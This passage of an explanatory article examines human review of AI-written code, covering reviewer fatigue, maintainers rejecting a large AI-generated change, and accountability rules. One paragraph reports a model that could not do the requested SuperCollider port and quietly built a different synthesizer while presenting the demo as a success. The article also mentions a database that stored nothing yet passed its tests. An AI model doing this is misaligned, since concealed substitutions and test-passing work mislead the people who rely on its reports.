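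To get an equivalent figure for AI-written code, researchers would need to give reviewers changes with known defects without telling them how many there are. The experiment by Singh and colleagues comes fairly close. It found that complexity mattered but the author label didn't, which suggests that the amount and difficulty of AI-written code could matter more than who wrote it.

The amount of code to review is growing. At the software company Honeycomb, the number of proposed changes roughly doubled in a year while the number of engineers grew by about 40%, which is about 43% more changes per engineer. The company has a large backlog of unreviewed code. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow there, told LeadDev that people who review code all day get tired and start approving everything. If so, a catch rate measured on alert reviewers would be too high for a busy team.

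A person who knows what a program is for can notice problems that tests miss. Sam Aaron, who develops music software, asked a model to make an existing synthesizer, SuperCollider, run in a web browser. Half an hour later the model returned a demo that produced sound. Aaron looked closer and found that the model, unable to do what he asked, had built a different synthesizer without saying so. The demo would have passed a test for sound, just as the database that stored nothing passed its tests. Krentsel and colleagues think a human expert would probably have rejected that database, however fast it was.

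### Decisions that are not about correctness

Reviewers also decide whether a project should accept a change. Osmani describes how the maintainers of the OCaml programming language rejected an AI-generated change of 13,000 lines that wasn't necessarily bad. Nobody had time to review so much code, and the maintainers found AI-written code more tiring to review than code written by people. A proof of correctness might have reduced the reading, but the maintainers would still have had to decide whether they wanted the feature and were willing to maintain 13,000 more lines for years.

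People sometimes discover what they want only when they see a program at work. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, a company's agent pays out its first four-figure refund, and the company then realises that refunds need human approval. The agent may have followed every written rule, in which case a check against those rules would have found nothing wrong.

Review also spreads knowledge of the code. Fong-Jones worries about changes that neither the submitter nor the reviewer understands. Osmani asks how the engineer on call would repair such code at two in the morning. A proof may guarantee that one part of a system behaves as specified, but the engineer still has to work out which part failed and what they can safely change.

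Finally, somebody has to be accountable for the result. Honeycomb's security certification requires a person to review every change, and Fong-Jones says the company is debating whether a person may approve a change based on an AI's review. Some of its teams avoid the problem by having several engineers guide the AI together while it writes. The engineers understand the code by the time it is finished, and their joint work satisfies the requirement for human review. So far this works best for new projects.

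Krentsel and colleagues would leave routine changes to automatic checks and reserve human attention for changes that could do serious damage, rest on uncertain assumptions or are hard to undo.
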